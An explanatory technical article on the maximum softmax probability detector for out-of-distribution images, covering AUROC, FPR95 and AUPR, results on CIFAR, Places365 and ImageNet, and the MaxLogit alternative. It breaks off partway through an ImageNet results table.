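# The maximum softmax probability detector and its weakness on large, fine-grained image datasets

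## How a classifier's top probability is used to spot unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that fall outside the categories a machine learning model learned in training. For an image classifier, which sorts images into a fixed list of classes, an OOD image is one that contains none of those classes. Images of the same kind as the training data, with the same classes, are in-distribution. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector takes the highest probability in the classifier's output and flags the image as OOD when that probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as a baseline, a simple method to compare better ones against. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrated deep learning, describes it as still the simplest and most widely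 used baseline.

An ordinary classifier has no option for "none of these". If its ten classes include airplanes, birds and trucks but no fruit, it will still assign one of the ten to a photograph of an apple. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives a medical example in which a model trained on certain types of skin lesion may, once in a clinic, receive images of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. A detector decides whether to trust the class the classifier chose. If not, the system can switch to a cautious fallback or pass the image to a person. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes these uses for self-driving cars and the search for new microorganisms.

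Whether an image is OOD depends on its content, not its quality. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class. Such a change in appearance is usually called covariate shift. OOD detection is closely related to open-set recognition, but researchers in open-set recognition typically split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown ones, while in OOD detection they usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that these fields overlap so much that people use their names interchangeably.

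### From logits to a probability

For each class, the last layer of a classifier outputs one raw number, the logit. A logit can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

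Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 0.94. A fairly modest lead in the logits thus produces a nearly certain prediction, and raising the top logit from 4 to 6 raises the MSP to 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute two problems to the exponential's fast growth: classifiers often give confident predictions that are wrong, and they rarely spread their probability evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar.

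Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Another detector, MaxLogit, skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as the score. Softmax probabilities must also sum to 1, so one class can gain probability only if others lose it. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, suggests that this constraint can inflate confidence on OOD images. Classifiers that assign several labels to one image avoid the constraint by passing each logit separately through a sigmoid function, which gives a probability between 0 and 1 regardless of the other classes.

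### The detection rule

Write $S(x)$ for the largest softmax probability that the classifier gives to image $x$. The detector compares it with a threshold $\gamma$:

- if $S(x) \geq \gamma$, accept the image as in-distribution and use the predicted class;
- if $S(x) < \gamma$, flag the image as OOD.

With a threshold of 0.8, the image with logits 4, 1 and 0 passes. An image with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an MSP of about 0.67, so the detector flags it. With $C$ classes, the MSP is always at least $1/C$, the value it takes when all classes are equally likely. This minimum is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the MSP so that a higher score means a less familiar image, but this doesn't change the detector.

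Setting the threshold $\gamma$ takes only in-distribution images. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) describes the usual choice, a value that lets through a high fraction of these images, such as 95%. MSP requires no OOD examples and no retraining of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues class it among the "post-hoc" methods, which act only when a finished classifier is in use. By contrast, the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trains the classifier further on a large collection of unrelated images, so that it learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for such images.

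MSP also takes little computation, because the classifier already produces the number. When Huang and Li timed several detectors on the same 60,000 images, MSP took 3.1 minutes, while the Mahalanobis method, which measures distances between the network's internal features, took 145.4 minutes.

Standard training does not guarantee that the rule will work. It rewards a classifier for giving high probability to the right class of each training image, but does not penalize confidence on images from elsewhere. Unfamiliar images tend to get a lower top probability, but this is an empirical pattern that researchers have to check for each kind of data. To check it, they need ways to measure how well a detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

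### AUROC: how often the order is right

A stricter threshold catches more OOD images but also rejects more normal ones, so results at a single threshold don't fully describe the detector's performance. The most common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image has a higher MSP than a randomly chosen OOD image.

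Suppose a test contains three in-distribution images with an MSP of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, and two OOD images with 0.70 and 0.30. These form six pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image. The images at 0.99 and 0.90 each score higher than both OOD images, which accounts for four pairs. The image at 0.40 scores higher than the one at 0.30 but lower than the one at 0.70. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%.

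A detector that scores images at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80% to 90% good, 70% to 80% fair, 60% to 70% poor, and anything lower a failure.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the five values above were changed, from highest to lowest, to 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995, the AUROC would still be 83%, even though every score would indicate near certainty. AUROC therefore measures ranking, not calibration, which is how well a classifier's probabilities match its actual success rate. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, should get 80 of them right.

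Deep networks often fail that standard. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on the same 100-class dataset. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration error rose under distribution shift, such as when images were altered, for every model compared, even after a correction for general over- or underconfidence.

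For an OOD image no class is correct, so any high probability is misleading. The MSP can still help detect such images if in-distribution images usually score higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from real digits was still 90%, because most real digits scored higher than the noise.

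A well-calibrated classifier can still fail to detect out-of-distribution images. Suppose it gives many in-distribution images a top probability of 0.40 and gets 40% of them right. Its calibration on those images is perfect, but if out-of-distribution images also score around 0.40, no threshold can separate the two groups.

### FPR95: one name for two measurements

A deployed detector needs one threshold, and AUROC does not show how many mistakes it makes at that threshold. Researchers therefore also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Lower values are better. However, researchers disagree about which images count as positives.

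Huang and Li treat in-distribution images as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD. The 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues appears to follow the same convention, since it defines FPR95 as the false positive rate at 95% recall and gives OOD images the higher scores. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD images as the positives.

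The five images from before show the difference, using 100% instead of 95% because there are so few images. Accepting all three in-distribution images requires lowering the threshold to 0.40. The detector then also accepts one of the two OOD images, the one at 0.70, for an error rate of 50%. Flagging both OOD images requires raising the threshold above 0.70. The detector then also flags one of the three in-distribution images, for an error rate of 33%.

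The gap can be much wider. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a detector with an AUROC of 84.7%. It raised false alarms on 46.3% of normal images when it caught 95% of the OOD ones, but it missed 80.1% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of the normal ones. Both figures could appear in a paper as "FPR95", so a reader has to check the definition before comparing papers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves mistakenly list Huang and Li among those who treat OOD images as positive, although Huang and Li's definition is the reverse. AUROC is the same under both definitions, because swapping the positives and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

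FPR95 has another weakness under the convention of Hendrycks and colleagues. The threshold that catches 95% of OOD images can change from one test set to the next, whereas a system in use needs a single threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed the effect of using a single threshold with ODIN, a modified version of the MSP detector, on a classifier of small photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD images from a set of object photographs, 11.4% from a set of scenes, and 50.9% from a set of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still fairly high, at 89.9%, even though it missed half of them at this threshold.

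### AUPR and the base rate

The third common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If OOD images are the positives, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD images that the detector flags. One standard way to compute the area is to rank the images from most to least suspicious, measure the precision at each OOD image, and average those values.

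In the five-image test, the most suspicious image has a top probability of 0.30. It is OOD, so precision at that point is 100%. The next image, at 0.40, is normal. The third, at 0.70, is OOD, so two of the first three images are OOD and precision is 67%. The average of these two precisions is 83%.

If the test contains ten normal images at each of the three scores instead of one, the same detector still has an AUROC of 83%. But ten normal images now come before the second OOD image, so precision at that point drops to 2 out of 12 and the AUPR falls to 58%.

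An AUPR means little without the base rate, the share of positives in the test. A random detector scores about 50% on AUROC whatever the mix of images, but its AUPR roughly equals the base rate. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR both with in-distribution images as the positives and with OOD images as the positives. In one of their tests, MSP scored 89% with in-distribution positives, compared with 33% for a random detector, and 97% with OOD positives, compared with 67%. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD image for every five in-distribution images, so a random detector would have an AUPR of about 17% with OOD images as the positives.

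Researchers disagree about whether AUPR is the better measure when anomalies are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can look deceptively good when negatives far outnumber positives. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that AUPR is not generally superior in that situation. They showed that swapping two adjacent examples ranked in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPR more near the top.

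In OOD detection, the most suspicious images rank highest. AUPR suits a team that can inspect only a few flagged images and wants those to be real anomalies. It is a poor guide when missing an anomaly is the worse mistake, because missed anomalies are far down the ranking. By this argument, the choice between AUPR and AUROC should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, rather than on the rarity of anomalies alone. AUROC is the safer default for comparing detectors with no particular use in mind, and it is the main measure in what follows.

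### The datasets

Six image collections supply most of the training data in the experiments on MSP. They range from ten classes to about 22,000.

| Dataset | Content | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, 60,000 training images | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small color photographs of objects and animals, 32×32 pixels, 50,000 training images | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size and number as in CIFAR-10, with more and narrower classes | 100 |
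| ImageNet-1K | Larger photographs of a wide range of objects and animals, 1.2 million training images | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-21K | The much larger collection from the same project | about 22,000 |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes, 1.8 million training images | 365 |

The two CIFAR sets are labeled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images, and Krizhevsky created them with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Their classes do not overlap, but some are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

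Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the classifier. Places365 is in-distribution for a scene classifier, but Huang and Li used part of it as OOD data for an ImageNet-1K classifier. Some of its scenes also appear among the ImageNet classes, so they hand-picked 50 categories that don't overlap with those classes.

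## The first tests on small datasets, 2016 and 2017

Hendrycks and Gimpel posted the first version of their paper in October 2016 and published a revised version at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations. They tested the maximum softmax probability on images, text and speech, using ordinary networks with no special training for detection. They changed some of the networks between the two versions, and a few results changed considerably.

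### Finding mistakes

In the other half of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability to find a classifier's mistakes on normal test data. They split the test set into correctly and incorrectly classified images and compared the top probabilities of the two groups. The AUROC is then the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher top probability than a random wrong one. It was 97% for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. On text, it ranged from 82% for judging whether a film review is positive to 96% for labeling the parts of speech in newspaper articles.

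Wrong predictions still had fairly high top probabilities, averaging 85% on MNIST, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100 in the first version. Hendrycks and Gimpel took this as a sign that the softmax probability is misleading when read on its own. But the averages are weaker evidence than they look, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a fifth of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence wrong.

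A high AUROC also didn't mean that errors were easy to find when they were rare. The first MNIST network misclassified 148 of the 10,000 test digits (1.48%). MSP detected these errors with an AUROC of 98%, but its AUPR with errors as the positives was 44%. That is far above the 1.5% of a random detector, but a person checking the digits with the lowest MSP would still have to look through many correct predictions.

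The two tasks can require different scores for the same input. When a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat with low confidence, the low score counts as a success in the error test but as a mistake in the OOD test, because the dog is in-distribution and should score high. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) later removed this conflict by merging the tasks, so that a detector should accept only the inputs that the classifier gets right.

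### Finding unfamiliar images

For the OOD tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel compared all of a dataset's test images with images from other sources. The CIFAR classifiers were wide residual networks, a common design for image recognition, and the OOD images were photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100.

The MNIST classifier was a much simpler network with three layers of 256 neurons. The inputs from outside MNIST were handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), letters in computer typefaces (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of random noise. The detector scored 96% on the handwritten characters but only 85% on the typeface letters. The score on typeface letters was lower than the score for CIFAR-100 against scenes, even though the network classified MNIST's ten digits almost perfectly.

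That 85% AUROC depended on the trained network as well as the detector and the two datasets. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST classifier of the same design and got 97.2% for MSP on notMNIST. On Gaussian noise, where each pixel is a random draw from a bell curve, they got 99.7% instead of 90%. They don't explain the difference, and it's hard to say whether it came from their network's slightly higher accuracy of 99.3%.

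### High confidence on noise

The MNIST network gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, which is high but lower than it typically gave real digits. A network that gets nearly every digit right can give most of them a top probability very close to 100%.

The absolute numbers still matter to anyone who sets a threshold by intuition. A threshold of 0.5 might seem reasonable for a classifier with ten classes. But if a share $q$ of the noise images scored below 0.5, the average over all of them could be at most

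$$0.5q + 1(1-q) = 1 - 0.5q$$

With an average score of 0.91 on noise, the detector would accept at least 82% of the noise. A threshold based on the scores of real digits avoids this mistake.

Lower confidence on OOD images doesn't guarantee better detection. In the first version of the paper, the CIFAR-10 network gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 98%, and the AUROC was 84%. The CIFAR-100 network gave SUN scenes an average top probability of only 69%, but the AUROC was lower, at 80%. That network misclassified a quarter of its test images, so it presumably gave many in-distribution images a low top probability too.

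### Weak results on text

Some of the text results were much worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as OOD data. The AUROC was 75%, which is "fair" on their scale. But the same procedure gave 92% and 95% on two collections of Reuters news stories.

The lowest AUROC, 61%, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on text from weblogs. On tweets, the same tagger's AUROC was 80%. The weblog text was closer in style to newspaper articles than the tweets were, and Hendrycks and Gimpel flagged it as unusually close to the training data. The tagger's average top probability on it was 93%.

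The tagging test was also a different kind of test, because the tagger's classes, such as nouns, still apply to blog posts, and it may well label many of the words correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a wider definition of OOD that covered any change in the source of the data, including what researchers now call covariate shift. The newsgroup result is a better warning of the problems unfamiliar classes can cause.

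In speech recognition, the detector worked only after an adjustment. The network outputs a "blank" symbol at most moments and a speech sound only occasionally, so its top probability is usually that of the blank, which is high for normal and abnormal recordings alike. Once Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank out of the softmax, MSP separated clean speech from speech with background noise at 98% to 100%. It reached 85% for Chinese speech given to a network trained on English.

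### From 10 classes to 100

The difference between 95% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100 is small, but it was larger in other experiments. The drop was 14 points in the first version of the paper, which used a network half as wide. Liang and colleagues tested MSP on LSUN, another collection of scenes, after shrinking the images to CIFAR size. They used DenseNet, which has more connections between layers, and the wide residual network from the revised paper. Zhang and colleagues later trained a third kind of network, ResNet-18, three times on each dataset and averaged the results over digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

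| Study | Network | OOD images | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, first version | Wide ResNet, narrower | SUN scenes | 94% | 80% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, revised version | Wide ResNet | SUN scenes | 95% | 91% |
| Liang and colleagues | Wide ResNet | LSUN scenes | 84.7% | 75.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | DenseNet | LSUN scenes | 95.4% | 70.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Four datasets | 90.7% | 77.8% |

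MSP did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 every time, by between 4 and 25 points. Several other things change along with the number of classes, so that number may not be the only cause. The two datasets have the same number of training images, so a CIFAR-100 classifier sees 500 examples of each class instead of 5,000. The 100 classes also form 20 groups of five related ones, according to Krizhevsky's page for the datasets. One group consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. A classifier may give maple and oak about half of the probability each, and the low maximum then makes MSP more likely to flag a tree from a known class as unfamiliar.

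Accuracy also changes, from 95.1% for Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers to 77.3% for their CIFAR-100 classifiers. Images that are hard to classify also tend to get lower detector scores. Liang and colleagues found this on a DenseNet with ODIN, their modified version of MSP. With the threshold set to accept 80% of in-distribution images, the network correctly classified 98.5% of those accepted but only about 82% of those rejected.

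The SUN test also includes scenes that match CIFAR-100 classes, such as mountain and skyscraper. A CIFAR-100 classifier that confidently recognizes a skyscraper in a SUN photograph is right, but the test counts this as a failure to detect an OOD image. CIFAR-10 has no scene classes, so the overlap affects only the CIFAR-100 result. Overlap can't fully explain the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 overlapping images from their scene dataset and still found a drop of 13 points.

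In two smaller experiments, Liang and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 images to a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images to one trained on CIFAR-100. MSP scored 89.0% in the first experiment and 76.1% in the second. Both experiments use the same two sets of images, so the similarity between the sets can't explain the gap, which must come from the classifiers or the classes they learned.

In the other experiment, they split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. Their wide residual network of the design Hendrycks and Gimpel used was about as accurate on 80 classes (79.5%) as on all 100 (79.3%). But on five sets of scene and object photographs, MSP scored 1.9 to 4.0 points higher with 80 classes. This is only weak evidence that the number of classes matters even at equal accuracy, because removing classes also removes some of the lookalikes, and differences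 this small might change if the networks were trained again. On the 20 held-out classes, MSP scored between 76.6% and 79.2%, depending on the network.

The CIFAR results show that MSP gets worse on the harder dataset, but they don't show why. Separating the possible causes would require experiments that vary the number of classes, their similarity and the classifier's accuracy one at a time.

### The abnormality module

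Hendrycks and Gimpel did not expect MSP to remain the best method, and the paper includes an attempt to beat it, which they called the abnormality module. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier together with a decoder, an extra part that tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features.
2. Freeze these parts and compute the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction.
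3. Train additional layers on normal and deliberately distorted examples, so that they output a score for how normal an input is.

For MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the distorted examples by blurring training digits, rotating them or adding Gaussian noise. Trained on these examples, the module scored a rounded 100% on all five OOD test sets. MSP on the same network averaged 93%, with 87% on notMNIST and 88% on Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise comparison favors the module because it was trained on noisy digits. It was not trained on any typeface letters, which make up notMNIST.

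In the speech tests, the module trained on artificial noise and had to detect Chinese speech and recorded noise from places such as restaurants and trains. Its average AUROC was 97%, compared with 80% for MSP. Restaurant noise showed one of the largest gains, from 68% to 95%. Background noise raised the network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so the top probability gave little sign of the change in the sound, which the module could still detect.

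Unlike MSP, the module needs a decoder, further training and abnormal examples to achieve these gains. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported no results for the module on CIFAR, so the paper does not show how well it would work on photographs.

### How MSP became the standard baseline

The simple MSP method lasted. In a survey, Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks himself, credit Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and making such detectors easier to evaluate. Earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, but Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, so anyone could repeat their tests. They also advised researchers to run MSP on their own classifiers and compare new methods with those results, rather than copy the paper's exact numbers.

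Liang and colleagues improved on the maximum softmax probability detector within a year with ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and cropped ImageNet photographs as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, ODIN cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

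Such large gains did not always carry over to other tests, partly because of the test images. Zhang and colleagues excluded two resized image sets that the ODIN experiments had used, because visible artifacts made detection too easy. On their CIFAR-10 benchmark, ODIN scored 82.9% on unfamiliar objects and 88.0% on the easier group of digits, textures and scenes. MSP scored 88.0% and 90.7%, and MaxLogit was within about half a point of MSP on both.

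Methods that train on outliers beat MSP by a clearer margin. *AOE* (2026) describes one that reaches 95.6% on the unfamiliar objects for CIFAR-10 and 88.3% for CIFAR-100, compared with MSP's 80.3% on CIFAR-100. Researchers still compare new scores with MSP. In November 2026, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported a score that builds on MSP and improves on it in every CIFAR test except recognizing CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar to a CIFAR-100 classifier.

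## ImageNet-1K and Places365: the case for the largest logit

MSP's weaker results on 100 classes in the CIFAR experiments had several possible causes. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that one of them, the similarity between classes, makes MSP a poor detector for large datasets, and that the largest logit works better. Their study of large-scale detection appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

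### How similar classes lower the top probability

ImageNet-1K has separate classes for Norfolk terriers and Norwich terriers, two small dogs that people easily confuse. As with maple and oak in CIFAR-100, a classifier that can't distinguish them splits the probability between them. With $k$ equally plausible breeds, the MSP can't exceed $1/k$, even if nearly all the probability is on terriers. A low MSP can therefore reflect uncertainty about the exact breed or about the whole image, so a detector based on it will flag some ordinary dogs as OOD.

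Hendrycks and colleagues say in their conference slides that many fine-grained classes dilute the softmax probability. They illustrate this by comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, which can take nearly all the probability for a photograph of a dog, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to divide it among breeds.

Their solution, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit directly:

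$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i z_i$$

As with MSP, a low MaxLogit marks the image as OOD. Logits don't have to sum to a fixed total, so several breeds can have high logits at once. MaxLogit also needs no retraining or extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it as a new baseline rather than a mathematical innovation, arguing that small datasets had hidden its advantage.

### An example with 1,000 classes

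Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes receives two images. The first shows a dog of a known breed, and three similar breeds each get a logit of 12. The second shows an object from none of the classes, but it looks a little like one of them, which gets a logit of 9. All other logits are 0. The two top probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{12}}{3e^{12} + 997} \approx 0.33 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + 999} \approx 0.89$$

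| Image | Logits | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 12 for three breeds, 0 for 997 classes | 0.33 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar object | 9 for one class, 0 for 999 classes | 0.89 | 9 |

MSP ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog, while MaxLogit ranks the two correctly. The classifier gives the three breeds a combined probability of 99.8%, but the dog's MSP is low because that probability is split among them. If only one breed had a logit of 12 and the other two had 0, the dog's MSP would be 0.99.

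The two scores have a simple relation. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class and rearranging gives

$$\max_i z_i = \ln(\text{MSP}) + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

For the dog, the terms on the right are −1.10 and 13.10, which add up to 12. For the unfamiliar object, they are −0.12 and 9.12, which add up to 9. The last term combines the evidence for all classes, and researchers later used it as a separate detector called the energy score. In this example, the dog's higher last term more than offsets its low MSP.

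### When MSP gets the order wrong

The MSP order reverses in the example because the dog has lookalikes and the other object doesn't. A large number of classes alone would not reverse it. If one image's largest logit is 12, another's is 9, and all their other logits are 0, their MSPs are 0.9999 and 0.9989 with ten classes, and 0.99 and 0.89 with a thousand. Adding classes lowers both values, but the image with the larger logit still scores higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every MSP doesn't change it if the order stays the same.

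Similar classes don't always give a familiar image a lower MSP than an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar object also resembled three classes equally, with a logit of 9 for each, its MSP would be 0.32, just below the dog's 0.33. The argument therefore requires that similar classes lower the MSP of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. This is plausible when the OOD images are unlike anything in the training set, but less so for an unknown dog breed, which may resemble several known breeds.

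In that case MaxLogit can fail instead of MSP. Suppose a photograph of an unknown breed gets logits of 10 for three known breeds, and a photograph of a teapot, a known class, gets one large logit, 9. The MSPs are 0.33 and 0.89, so MSP ranks the two correctly. MaxLogit reverses them because 10 is larger than 9. Which detector is better depends on how often each situation occurs, which can only be determined by experiment.

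Hendrycks and colleagues add that the number of classes does not affect the logits, because they are unnormalized. That is true of any single logit in a trained classifier, but the largest of a thousand logits tends to be higher than the largest of ten. If an unfamiliar image's logits were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the largest would average about 3.1 with ten classes and 6.5 with a thousand. A familiar image's largest logit usually comes from the correct class, so it may rise less as classes are added. More classes could therefore narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images and hurt MaxLogit as well.

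### Why the largest logit means anything at all

Another difficulty lies in how classifiers learn. The standard training loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Adding a constant to every logit subtracts it from the first term of the loss and adds it to the second, so the loss stays the same. A classifier could therefore give the familiar dog logits of 0 for the three breeds and −12 for everything else without changing the loss, the probabilities or the MSP. But its largest logit would be 0, well below the unfamiliar object's 9. The loss doesn't directly reward a large top logit, so MaxLogit's success needs another explanation.

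Part of the explanation is how training adjusts the last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. In a step of ordinary gradient descent on an image, the weights for class $i$ change in proportion to $t_i - p_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and $p_i$ is the softmax probability. These differences add up to zero over all classes, so the step doesn't change the average of the weights over the classes, which usually starts close to zero. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights during training, brings this average even closer to zero.

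As a result, the logits of almost any image average roughly zero, so the largest logit shows how far the top class is ahead of the average class. MSP depends mainly on the top class's lead over its closest rivals, because the exponential makes distant classes contribute little. The familiar dog's top breed is 12 ahead of the average class and level with its closest rival.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) offers an intuitive reason why the top class should have a bigger lead over the average on familiar images. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of the patterns that the network learned to detect, so the network's features respond weakly and the logits are lower. On an MNIST classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for real digits and 10.8, 8.8 and 3.4 for digits altered by three different methods to fool the classifier.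 The altered images still showed digits, so a small top logit can also be a sign of tampering.

*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a more formal version, in which the largest logit measures how many attributes of the known classes an image contains. Its conclusion that familiar images score higher depends on an assumed link between those attributes and the logits. By the same reasoning, MaxLogit should do worse on unfamiliar images that share many attributes with the known classes.

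Direct measurements fit this explanation. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images from highest to lowest. The average logit was often similar for the two groups, but familiar images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes. The measurements used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so the result doesn't depend on one style of training.

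### How the two detectors compared on Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, trained on either Places365 or ImageNet-1K. They used no OOD images for training or tuning. Three of the test sets were synthetic:

- Gaussian noise;
- Rademacher noise, with each pixel at either its minimum or its maximum value;
- blobs, which are computer-generated shapes with more structure than noise.

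The others contain photographs. Textures has close-ups of surfaces and patterns, and Places69 has scenes from 69 classes that are not in Places365. The table gives the results for the Places365 classifier. FPR95 here appears to measure how often normal images are wrongly flagged as OOD.

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% | 10% | 6% |
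| Rademacher noise | 89% | 93% | 20% | 10% |
| Blobs | 72% | 98% | 59% | 6% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% | 86% | 72% |
| Places69 | 61% | 64% | 88% | 89% |
| Mean, as reported | 76.0% | 85.8% | 52.6% | 36.6% |

The average AUROC rose by almost 10 points, the largest gain in these experiments. But more than half of that gain came from the blobs, and blobs and textures together accounted for about 80% of it. Without the blobs, the average gain would be 6 points.

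Places69 is the most realistic of the five tests, because a deployed scene classifier is far more likely to meet a new kind of scene than a computer-generated blob. MaxLogit raised the AUROC by only 3 points over MSP, to 64%, which is "poor" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. To catch 95% of the new scenes, either detector would have to flag nearly nine in ten normal ones, and MaxLogit was one point worse than MSP on this measure.

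The differences between the five tests must come from the OOD images, because all five use the same familiar images, with the same MSPs and logits. Moving familiar images with lookalikes up the ranking therefore can't by itself explain why MaxLogit's gain is 26 points on blobs and 3 on new scenes. Blobs probably get small logits with one class clearly ahead, which gives a high MSP but a low MaxLogit. New scenes share sky, walls and furniture with familiar ones, so their logits are probably about as large.

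### ImageNet-1K and its uneven averages

The tests of the ImageNet-1K classifier used the same synthetic images and textures, along with scenes from LSUN and Places365. Some of the scene photographs may contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, so no detector can get a perfect score.

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
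| Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 21% | 4% |
| Blobs | 80% | 79% | 26% | 32% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 68% | 56% |
| LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% | 66% | 63% |
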